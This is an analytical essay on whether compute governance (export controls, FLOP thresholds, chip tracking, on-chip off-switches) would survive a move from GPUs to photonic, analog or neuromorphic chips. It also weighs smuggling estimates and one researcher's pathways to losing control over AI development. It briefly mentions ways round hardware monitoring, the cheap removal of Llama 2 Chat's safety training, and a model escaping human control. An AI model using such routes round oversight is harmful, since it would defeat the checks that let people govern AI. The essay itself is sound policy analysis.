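# Whether compute governance would survive a shift away from GPU-based computing

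## What compute governance relies on and what a shift from GPUs would change

Compute governance means using control over computing hardware, or knowledge of who has it, to govern how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Developers build AI models using data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to take back once they are public. Compute comes from physical machines, which someone has to manufacture, ship, house and power, and a government can intervene at each of those stages. The United States, for example, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

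Most frontier AI so far has run on GPUs (graphics processing units), programmable chips with many parallel arithmetic units. Engineers designed them to draw images, and AI researchers began using them for neural networks around 2010. Other kinds of chip now compete with them, and some proposed replacements work on different physical principles. How well compute governance would survive a move to such hardware depends on which features of today's chips it relies on.

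Training is the process that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The usual unit of computation for both is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number a chip performs per second. One training run takes far more FLOP than one answer, but inference for all users together takes most of the world's AI compute.

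### Four properties

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of why compute is governable: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. Several of the 19 co-authors worked at OpenAI, and in a summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues concede that readers may reasonably suspect a bias toward AI developers.

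Large AI data centers are detectable because of their size. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each server holds eight GPUs and draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. Sites have since grown about fortyfold. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's AI computing capacity, uses satellite images and permits to track 96 large AI data centers with 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. An operator could still hide a facility underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite images don't show which models a data center runs.

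Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Information is harder to restrict. The US government tried to limit access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A few companies also control access to most AI chips. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and most other developers rent theirs.

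Quantifiability is what makes numerical rules possible. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The arithmetic that connects such a threshold to hardware is simple:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at its peak. If 20,000 of them sustain 40% of that rate, the cluster performs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reaches a total of 10²⁶ after about 145 days. An inspector who knows the type and number of chips can therefore work out how soon a developer could pass the 10²⁶ threshold.

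Operation counts are an imperfect measure even of today's chips because they miss much of what a chip can do in practice. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw 8-bit operation rate grew only 2.6-fold.

### The supply chain

The fourth property strengthens the other three because chips are easier to count and withhold when few companies can make them. Four steps matter most.

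The first is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. They took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The second is leading-edge fabrication. Sastry and colleagues report that in 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometers and below, with Samsung holding the rest. (The nanometer figure is now a label for a generation of technology and no longer a measurement.)

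The third is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. The fourth is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory stacks into one unit.

Huawei's production of AI chips shows how much a single step can matter. Epoch AI calls HBM the key bottleneck and estimates that the Chinese company's yearly output, measured in compute, is less than 4% of Nvidia's. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made HBM alone, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028. Some of the other steps have workarounds. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes how China might expand its own foundries and use advanced packaging to offset its limited access to TSMC's best processes.

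### The levers

Governments and researchers have proposed many policies that use these properties. Most fall under one of four headings:

| Lever | How it works | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A government refuses licenses for chips, or for the equipment to make them | Excludability, few suppliers |
| Training compute thresholds | Legal duties begin above a set number of operations | Quantifiability |
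| Cloud reporting | Companies that rent out chips identify large customers and report heavy use | Few owners, quantifiability |
| On-chip mechanisms | The chip itself reports on its use or limits it | Few designers, excludability |

Export controls have been in force for four years, but on-chip mechanisms were mostly ideas when Heim and colleagues wrote. One proposal was a chip that could make fast connections to only a few others, so that a buyer could not assemble thousands of them for a large training run. No such chip existed then. Another proposal was to divide a digital "start switch" for risky training runs among several parties.

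### Three degrees of hardware change

"A shift away from GPUs" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement about compute governance comes from running them together.

The mildest shift is a move to other digital accelerators, such as Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) and Amazon's Trainium. These chips, which their owners designed for neural networks, do the same kind of digital arithmetic as a GPU.

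A larger change would keep the arithmetic and replace the physics. Neural networks spend most of their operations multiplying a matrix of weights by a list of inputs. For each output the chip computes

yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

which means multiplying every input by its weight and adding up the results. A digital chip does this with logic gates. An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny memory cell and applies the inputs as voltages. The current through each cell is then the product of the two, and the currents add up by themselves where the wires meet. Photonic chips do something similar with light. One can still count multiplications on such a machine, but their precision depends on noise in the device and not on a fixed number of bits.

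The most radical change would be to machines that compute in a different way. Some neuromorphic chips, for example, pass brief spikes between artificial neurons and do little when no signal arrives. Their workload therefore depends on the input, and a count of floating-point operations may not describe it at all. Developers would probably also have to adapt their models and training methods to the hardware, whereas a photonic or in-memory chip could in principle run something close to today's models.

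### How far the shift has already gone

The move to other digital accelerators is well under way. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom, Google's partner in making the TPU, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing capacity equal to 2 million H100s, double that of the previous quarter. Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to Google's TPUs. Amazon fills its data centers with Trainium chips, and its site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, is the largest AI data center by power on Epoch AI's list, at 1,037 megawatts.

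Compute governance has so far handled this change without much trouble, partly because the new chips need the same scarce inputs. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), the first chip on Broadcom's newest platform for custom accelerators combines four 2-nanometer processor dies with six HBM modules in one package. Nvidia loses some control over chip design when customers switch to such chips, but the chips still depend on leading-edge fabrication, HBM and packaging.

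The other reason is that US export controls set limits on performance and do not single out GPUs. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes the October 2022 rules as covering all advanced chips "with certain characteristics". The central measure today is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operation rate by the bit length of its operations. Most digital chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so a chip gets a similar score at 8 bits and at 16. A TPU is as easy to score as a GPU. The 2023 executive order's reporting rule for computing clusters also applied regardless of chip type, covering any cluster with fast enough networking and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second.

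Once a performance limit is set, designers can also make chips that stay under it. Nvidia developed the H20 chip to comply with the earlier controls, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before the Commerce Department imposed a further license requirement in April 2025.

The switch to custom chips has made computing power somewhat harder to track. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. This works for any digital accelerator, but it also requires knowing how many chips exist. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia, which reports revenue from chip sales, and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium, for which it relies on indirect evidence. The database covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so it would not include a start-up with a photonic processor.

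Power is also an inconsistent measure of compute, even among sites that use conventional digital chips. New Carlisle, in Indiana, draws more electricity than Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, but supplies 818,000 H100-equivalents compared with 1,112,000 at Colossus 2. Colossus 2 therefore supplies about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt, roughly 50% more than New Carlisle's 790 or so.

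### What it would mean to survive

Heim and colleagues distinguish between absolute and relative capability. As hardware and algorithms improve, any given level of AI capability becomes cheaper to reach. A rule meant to keep most actors from getting a particular dangerous capability will therefore weaken over time, and radically better hardware would weaken it faster. A rule for the most capable models of the day is more durable, because as long as more compute keeps producing better models, the leading developers will keep buying more of it than anyone else, and they will remain few.

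Compute governance survives a hardware shift, in what seems the most useful sense, if authorities can still find, measure and, if necessary, withhold the hardware that frontier developers need, about as well as they can now. The wording of particular rules can change. Heim and colleagues expect thresholds and control lists to go out of date fairly quickly anyway, and recommend regular reviews. A shift could also weaken some levers and not others. For example, a new type of chip might make a FLOP threshold useless but leave export controls on its manufacturing equipment effective.

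"As well as they can now" is a modest standard, because restricted chips already get past the present system. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) gave the figure in November, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeated it on December 4 with some of the reasoning behind it. The estimate comes from the firm's private model, which tracks AI chips from production to destination. The firm finds that, year after year, more GPUs leave the countries that make them than data centers outside China report having installed.

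Public trade statistics support the same conclusion. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. The figures differ because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server sent through Malaysia appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's as an export to China. Some of this trade is legal, since the customs category includes ordinary servers. But the goods arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which Nanos and colleagues take as a sign of AI hardware. They estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

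These statistics make large-scale smuggling hard to deny, but the 1.5-gigawatt figure comes from a model that outsiders cannot check, not from the statistics themselves. It is also unclear whether the figure covers only the chips or the entire facilities that house them, which typically draw about twice as much power. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts it to as many as 1.5 million GPUs, at one kilowatt each. If the figure covers entire facilities, the number of GPUs would be about half that.

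Epoch AI's estimate is lower. It combined alleged cases of diversion, scaled up to account for undetected ones, with reporting on the number and size of sellers in China's gray market. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At their rated 700 watts each, 660,000 H100s would draw less than half a gigawatt. The SemiAnalysis figure includes most of another year, which may explain part of the difference.

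Nvidia has called the smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Physical evidence of it continues to turn up, including a GB300 NVL72 rack, one of Nvidia's most powerful products, at a Chinese data center (The Business Times, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). Chinese companies also rent restricted chips abroad, which was generally legal until a US rule restricted it in November 2026. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

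Even so, the controls have kept Chinese developers well short of the computing capacity they would otherwise have bought. SemiAnalysis can estimate the leak only because a handful of companies make nearly all the chips, so an analyst can compare what those companies ship with what data centers install. If many small manufacturers made unfamiliar hardware, shipments would be much harder to count.

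## The case that new hardware would undermine compute governance

People who expect new hardware to undermine compute governance think that its main supports, such as the small number of chipmakers, are features of the chip industry as it happens to be now. Parts of their argument appear in work on arms control, photonics and neuromorphic chips. Put together in its strongest form, it has five premises:

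1. New hardware would let a developer reach a dangerous level of capability with far less power and space than a GPU data center needs.
2. Companies could make the new chips outside the few factories that make today's.
3. Counts of operations would stop indicating what a system can do.
4. Controls designed for GPUs would not carry over to the new chips.
5. Governments would change their rules too slowly to catch up.

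The conclusion is that governments could no longer find, measure or withhold the hardware that matters.

### The evidence for each premise

Sastry and colleagues think compute governance works best when a given capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data center. Better hardware weakens the last two conditions, because it makes compute cheaper and can reduce the size of the data center needed.

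If new chips did the work of 20,000 H100s on a hundredth of the energy (an illustrative figure), a site that now needs 25 megawatts would need about 250 kilowatts, roughly what 200 H100s draw. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that depends on finding such sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. Their draft restricts the design of more efficient chips partly because such chips would make a data center easier to conceal. Uranium enrichment similarly became harder to detect when compact centrifuges replaced much larger plants.

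The claim about factories rests mainly on photonic chips. Their components must be much larger than modern transistors to guide light waves, so older equipment can make them. CSIS's *Controlling Light*, an analysis from around 2023 by a Washington think tank, quotes Chinese executives who saw this as a way around US export controls. It also describes ACCEL, a chip from Tsinghua University that combines light with analog electronics. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC reportedly made it with a decades-old 180-nanometer process, and the university claimed that it ran certain computer vision tasks 3,000 times faster than a leading GPU. Liu (2026), in *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, reported on a company that claims it can make optical chips without EUV machines or the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

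Most of these claims come from people with something to sell or a policy to promote. Liu notes a debate over whether the nanoimprint technique can achieve the necessary volumes and yields. CSIS judged that optical computing was possibly decades away. Jiang (2026) reports in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* that the head of a new photonic computing laboratory in Shanghai still sees fundamental scientific problems to solve. A photonic processor also needs electronics around it. For example, the American company Lightmatter reportedly paired photonics made at 90 nanometers with electronics made at 12.

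Operation counts are hardest to defend for machines that don't use ordinary numbers. Scher and colleagues count operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or in the format the developer used, whichever total is higher. That method covers any digital chip that works with ordinary numbers, but a spiking neuromorphic chip has no number format to convert.

On-chip controls depend even more on particular products. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms for monitoring AI hardware, verifying its use or enforcing limits on it. Several of the most concrete build on features of Nvidia's H100, such as its operation counters and the secret keys that Nvidia fuses into each chip. Other chips may lack these features. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a 2025 proposal for chips that stop working without a renewed license, says such switches would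 need substantial help from the leading chip designers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) lists support for mixed types of accelerator as an unsolved problem.

Many of the on-chip mechanisms that a hardware shift would undermine do not exist yet, though. Ansari says both tamper-resistant operation counting and off-switches still need research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would then take another four years to spread. If developers changed hardware during those years, some of the work would have to start again.

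There is some evidence that rules change slowly. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Regulators can change that number, but the law has no formula for doing so. The training compute of frontier models, meanwhile, had been doubling about every six months. New hardware might require regulators to change the unit of measurement as well as the number. The US government has changed its export controls faster, tightening its October 2022 rules a year later.

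### Barnett's pathways

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks more broadly what could leave governments unable to restrain AI development if they ever decided they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

He assumes a regime based on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Governments would ban training runs above a compute limit and move all sizeable clusters into monitored data centers. They would track new chips from the factory, check what the chips are used for, restrict research that could undermine the limit, and verify one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

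The draft treaty is much stricter than anything now in force. It sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, and requires monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the limit. An undeclared machine ten times as fast as those 16 chips would reach it in about ten weeks.

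The treaty would cover such a machine in principle, because it measures clusters by their capacity. But it also defines AI chips as a subset of chips made at 28 nanometers or finer. Read literally, that definition excludes a 180-nanometer chip like ACCEL, however fast it is. A Lightmatter-style processor might still fall under the treaty because its electronics are made at 12 nanometers.

Barnett identifies 15 pathways by which governments could lose the option of restraint, and rates how reversible each one is:

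| Area | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Subversion of chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | None |
| Training limits | None | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling |
| Dangerous models | None | None | Development; release; release of autonomous models |
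| Politics | AI companies' influence; refusal of verification; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | None |

These are one researcher's judgments on a coarse scale. Barnett writes, for example, that distributing existing chips very widely might be effectively irreversible, but that governments could recover chips from hidden facilities if they had enough political support.

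Barnett gives none of the hardware pathways the worst rating. The pathway closest to a shift away from GPUs is losing track of new chip production. In his analysis, this could lead directly to a catastrophically dangerous model, and it would make distributed training (splitting one training run across many sites) more dangerous because more unmonitored chips would be available. He considers a new way of making chips without giant factories, but calls it speculative and unlikely in the near term because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. He also expects new production to be considerably easier to track than chips already sold.

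The "new paradigms" pathway mostly concerns AI methods rather than hardware. Barnett means methods that need dramatically less compute, and models that become more capable when they run for longer. Either could make a limit on training compute ineffective even if everyone still used GPUs. He adds that if running a model for longer takes enough compute, it may be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitor.

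The current trends Barnett cites in *The Closing Window* are the spread of ordinary AI chips, distributed training, the automation of AI research and the growing capability of models. The paper is therefore better evidence that strict compute governance is fragile than that new hardware will break it.

His argument about timing still applies. Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so he advises governments to act early, for instance by keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept verification later. A cautious government might take that advice even if it thought a hardware shift was unlikely. But the same reasoning applies to any unlikely threat, so it isn't enough to determine how much attention photonic chips deserve compared with smuggling, which is already happening.

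### Rules for neuromorphic systems

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that current AI rules assume a model that its developer trains centrally, on conventional chips, and then leaves unchanged. Neuromorphic systems can depart from these assumptions. FLOP counts give little information about them. Some adjust their own weights as they run, so a system may have changed within a month of an audit. And if a device keeps learning from sensor data, its maker can't document the training data as the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

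Only the point about FLOP directly concerns compute governance. Its main evidence is a test of NorthPole, an IBM chip with its memory next to its processing units. Sixteen NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 672 watts, producing 28,356 tokens (pieces of text) per second. That was about 73 times an H100 GPU's output per watt. Kashif and colleagues conclude that FLOP-based rules would not capture such efficiency gains.

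The comparison overstates NorthPole's advantage. NorthPole's cards processed requests in batches of 28, while the H100 processed them one at a time, which gives quick replies but leaves most of a GPU's capacity idle. NorthPole also used 4-bit numbers throughout, whereas the H100 did part of the work at 16 bits. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts NorthPole's advantage over the H100 at up to fivefold on vision tasks.

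A bigger problem is that the thresholds in the AI Act and the 2023 executive order count the operations used to train a model. NorthPole ran a model that had already been trained, so its efficiency did not change that count. The operations it performed are also not hard to count, since a model of this type needs roughly two per parameter for each token, or about 6 billion per token here, on any chip. The survey classifies NorthPole as near-memory inference hardware and applies the neuromorphic label only to chips such as Intel's Loihi 2, which it describes as a research platform.

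NorthPole would also be a poor choice for secretly running a stolen frontier model. Each card has 192 megabytes of memory. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte, which would fill more than 5,000 cards drawing about 220 kilowatts. Sixteen H100s could hold the same weights while drawing about 11 kilowatts, though they would probably serve far fewer users.

The paper is more convincing about small devices. Kashif and colleagues have in mind applications such as cars and medical monitors, and one of their efficiency figures comes from recognizing handwritten digits, which takes about 0.0025 millijoules per image on Loihi 2 and 10 to 30 millijoules on a GPU. They suggest that manufacturers publish the energy a chip uses per output on a standard task, and that devices log the share of weights that change over a given period, since a sudden jump could reveal new learning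 or tampering. A regulator who has to certify a heart monitor could use both measures. But compute governance was never meant to cover heart monitors, and the fact that they escape a FLOP threshold does not show whether frontier developers could too.

Continuous learning would matter more if it worked at frontier scale. A limit on training compute assumes that training ends at some point. If a large model kept learning from its users, regulators would have to decide which of its operations counted as training. Barnett also notes that the line between training and inference could blur. But GPUs could run such a model too, so this problem could arise without a change of hardware.

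### Which premises need each other

The premises can be true or false independently of each other. TSMC might still make an efficient new chip, and a chip from an old factory might need as much power as a GPU. The consequences of the premises are more closely linked.

Suppose the new chips are very efficient but only a handful of factories can make them. Satellites might miss the data centers, but governments could still trace the chips through production and sales records. Smuggled chips would escape this tracing, and greater efficiency would make each one more valuable and easier to hide.

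If many factories could make the chips but frontier data centers stayed enormous, export controls on the chips would largely fail. Governments could still see the data centers and regulate developers in their own territory. They would lose sight of the hardware entirely only if data centers were small and nobody could track chip production. Faster rulemaking would not help much in that case, because regulators still could not find the data centers.

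If FLOP stopped working as a measure, training thresholds would fail until regulators found another one. If old on-chip controls didn't fit the new chips, designers could in principle build new controls. Neither failure would last unless governments were slow to respond or had no influence over the new designers. Even then, export controls on chipmaking equipment and satellite monitoring of large sites could continue.

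The argument also holds only if the new hardware can do what frontier developers need. If it can only run finished models, developers will keep training on GPUs or similar chips, where governments can still watch them. Cheap inference hardware would matter most after someone had released or stolen the weights of a dangerous model. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. He thinks it could already be effectively impossible to stop people from running a released model on today's chips, so new ones would add little to that problem.

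## The case that compute governance would survive new hardware

Chips have become far more efficient over the past decade, and AI data centers have become larger, not smaller. People who think compute governance would survive new hardware expect this pattern to continue. Their argument has five steps:

1. Developers spend gains in efficiency on larger systems, because larger systems produce better models.
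2. At that scale, any kind of hardware needs land, electricity and cooling.
3. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and the same will be true of new kinds.
4. Novel chips will work inside ordinary digital servers, next to processors and memory that governments already know how to control.
5. A change of hardware takes years and happens in public, so regulators will have time to adapt.

If all five hold, authorities could still find, measure and withhold the hardware that frontier developers need, though they would have to rewrite some of their rules.

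### Efficiency and scale

Nvidia reports that it has cut the energy per computation a thousandfold, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026). Yet its most powerful systems give off ten times as much heat as those of a few years ago. A rack of 72 B200 GPUs draws 120 kilowatts, about as much as 120 average American households.

Spending is better evidence than rack density, because denser racks could simply mean fewer racks. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the computation a dollar buys on GPUs for machine learning doubled about every two years, which would be a sixteenfold gain between 2013 and 2021. AI companies increased their investment thirtyfold over the same period rather than keep the savings. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up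 to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023.

The claim about land and power depends on developers continuing to use efficiency gains for more computation. Practically all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, whether the chip works with transistors, analog currents or light, so the need for cooling rises and falls with power use. With hardware a hundred times as efficient, the New Carlisle data center could do its present work on about 10 megawatts, and it would need a gigawatt again only if its users wanted a hundred times as much computation. Frontier developers probably would want that much, but a group content with today's capabilities would not.

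### Factories and servers

Chip manufacturing remains about as concentrated as it was in 2020. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review puts TSMC's share of advanced production in 2024 at 90%, and notes that a new factory can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build. Barnett accepts this part of the case, although he thinks governments are losing their ability to restrain AI. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that tracking new chips will remain workable at compute thresholds too low for finding hidden data centers.

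All of this describes the industry that makes today's chips, and the argument works only if it is also true of their successors. One chokepoint, high-bandwidth memory, could disappear without a shift to chips based on exotic physics. Some newer digital designs keep a model's data in SRAM, fast memory built into the processor, and *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a forum post, points out that high-bandwidth memory is not a bottleneck for them. Export controls may also reduce the industry concentration they rely on. The Stanford review predicts that they will push China toward a supply chain more separate from the West and less vulnerable to its pressure.

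The claim about servers has support from people who are trying to replace conventional chips. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that let the natural behavior of a circuit do part of the calculation. A conventional chip spends energy suppressing noise and keeping its parts in step, while a physics-based chip would tolerate noise and timing differences, or even use them. Aifer and colleagues, many of whom work at the start-up Normal Computing, expect these chips to work alongside GPUs in mixed systems, because few algorithms would run well on the new hardware from beginning to end.

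Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, sets a limit on what such a combination can gain. If a fraction *x* of a program's running time can move to the new chip, then

maximum speedup = 1 / (1 − *x*)

even if the new chip takes no time at all. When 90% of the work can move, the whole program runs at most ten times as fast, since the GPUs still have to do the other 10%.

Developers would therefore still need GPUs, which helps export controls, but they could need far fewer. In the same example, a tenth as many GPUs would be enough to do the same work in the same time, and at 99% a hundredth would be enough. A limit on the number of GPUs in a cluster would then miss most of the cluster's real capacity. Whether GPUs remained a useful chokepoint would depend on how much work was left for them, which nobody can know before the new chips exist. Aifer and colleagues hope that their approach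 will widen access to AI, and they list the concentration of AI in a few large companies and governments among the problems to solve.

### Lead time

Designing a new chip can cost more than $100 million and take over two years, according to the Stanford review. Aifer and colleagues think engineers will have to design the algorithms and hardware for physics-based chips together, so these chips would probably take longer. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the papers by Pilz and colleagues and by Sastry and colleagues, noted in an earlier series of blog posts, *Transformative AI and Compute*, that integrated circuits have been the dominant way of computing for about 50 years, while researchers developed alternatives. He advised forecasters to keep checking which alternatives could become practical within the next decade.

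He also expected the whole field to switch once an alternative became cheaper and more efficient. Progress toward that point would be slow and visible, but the switch itself might be quick. The two-year figure also assumes that human engineers do the work. Pilz and colleagues raise the possibility that capable AI models will speed up hardware research, which would shorten the warning and give the leading developers a further advantage.

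So far, few people working on compute governance seem to be using the time they have to prepare for new hardware. Ansari reviewed on-chip mechanisms but did not systematically cover neuromorphic, quantum or optical hardware, and says the implications of the last two remain less explored. Sastry and colleagues discuss the subject only in a footnote.

### Governing a moving frontier

Even if some of these steps fail and powerful hardware becomes cheap and common, an argument in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) might still hold. The paper proposes fitting AI chips with an extra processor that could prove how the chip was used or block certain uses. One objection to such schemes is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

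Like Heim and colleagues, Aarne and Petrie reply that the developers with the most compute will stay ahead because better algorithms help them too. They add that those developers can use their stronger models to build defenses against weaker ones, so an international agreement would probably need to cover only the most advanced models at any given time.

Pilz and colleagues give this reasoning a formal basis. They write a model's performance as

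*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *i* is the money a developer invests in training compute, *f*ₕ turns money into operations, and *f*ₐ turns operations into performance. Better hardware raises *f*ₕ. This has an "access effect", because a given performance costs less, and a "performance effect", because a given investment buys more. If chips became a hundred times as cost-effective, a developer with $1 million could train what used to take $100 million. A developer with $1 billion could train what used to take $100 billion, and would still have a thousand times as much compute as the smaller one.

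A lead in compute gives a lead in capability only if extra compute keeps improving models. Where performance has a ceiling, small developers catch up. Programs that recognize handwritten digits, for instance, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute now hardly improves them.

The model also assumes that everyone benefits equally from an improvement. Aarne and Petrie were writing about algorithms, and hardware is easier to keep from others. That could strengthen their argument, since Google, Amazon and Meta design their own chips and probably get them earlier and more cheaply than outsiders do. But the argument could fail if China developed a photonic processor that American companies could not buy, because the developers with the most GPUs might then lose their lead.

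### A lead or a level

The argument about the moving frontier also depends on the danger lying in being ahead rather than in reaching a particular level of capability. This is plausible for some risks. A model that escapes human control is probably most dangerous if no other system can match it, and in a military rivalry each side cares about its position relative to the other.

Other risks depend on a model's absolute level of capability. Pilz and colleagues give the example of biology, where even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone had designed with a somewhat weaker one. Barnett wants to prevent anyone from building catastrophically dangerous models, including models that could merely help to develop the directly harmful ones, so the level he wants to keep out of reach is even lower. He thinks compute governance would probably be infeasible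 if a single consumer GPU were enough to train such a model, however far ahead the leaders were.

For a risk of this kind, watching the leaders buys time. How much depends on the gap in budgets and the speed of progress:

delay = log(budget ratio) / log(yearly gain in efficiency)

Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Combining these with the two-year doubling for hardware gives a rough idea of when a developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget could repeat what the leader has done, assuming that the smaller budget stays constant and both have the same chips and algorithms:

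| Yearly algorithmic gain | Delay on present hardware trends | Delay after a sudden hundredfold hardware gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 60-fold | 1.6 years | 0.5 years |

New hardware could therefore leave governments much less time to prepare. But the difference between the slow and fast estimates of algorithmic progress matters just as much, and that progress is already happening on GPUs. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time", and they want governments to use that time to build defenses.

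### What proponents concede

In their section on the limits of compute governance, Sastry and colleagues write that better algorithms, cheaper chips and decentralized training make AI "somewhat less governable" each year, and that they don't know whether these trends have a limit. Their case for continued control depends on frontier models, and they accept that it would weaken if scaling stopped producing better models or if developers could spread large training runs across many sites.

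Sastry and colleagues also accept that some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. The 2023 US executive order accordingly set its reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequence data at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Modifying a model can take even less compute. Researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public. Sastry and colleagues say that compute governance can't reliably reach hardware on this scale, and they would exempt small-scale computing anyway to protect privacy.

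The boundary of that exemption may not last. They estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, which made them easy to single out. But they see no basic obstacle to training models on many linked gaming GPUs, and they expect governments to rely more on other tools if consumer and AI hardware become hard to tell apart. *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*, a summary of an interview with Heim, raises the possibility that a home computer will do the work of a specialized AI supercomputer within a decade or two. If so, compute governance might be workable only for a brief period.

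Sastry and colleagues are more confident about novel hardware. In a footnote, they describe quantum computers as distant and poorly suited to training, neuromorphic chips as useful mainly for inference and likely to need the silicon supply chain in the short term, and optical computing as mostly speculative. They add that better hardware would not remove the need for computing power. That is surely right, but the machines that provide it could still be small, hard to count and available from many suppliers.

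### Where the two positions part

Evidence about chips cannot settle whether a government should worry more about the lead or the level. Most of the other disagreements are about facts:

1. Can analog, photonic and in-memory chips train frontier models, or only run finished ones?
2. Would more efficient hardware make AI data centers smaller, or would developers fill sites of the same size with more computation?
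3. How small a facility can authorities find by its power, heat and buildings? The history of uranium enrichment bears on this.
4. Would new hardware disperse the supply chain, or would it create new chokepoints? Part of the answer depends on whether start-ups with rival technologies stay independent or large chip companies buy them.
5. Can designers move on-chip verification and licensing to other accelerators?
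6. How much could governments achieve with controls that do not depend on the type of chip?
7. Can regulators change their definitions and thresholds as quickly as developers change their hardware?

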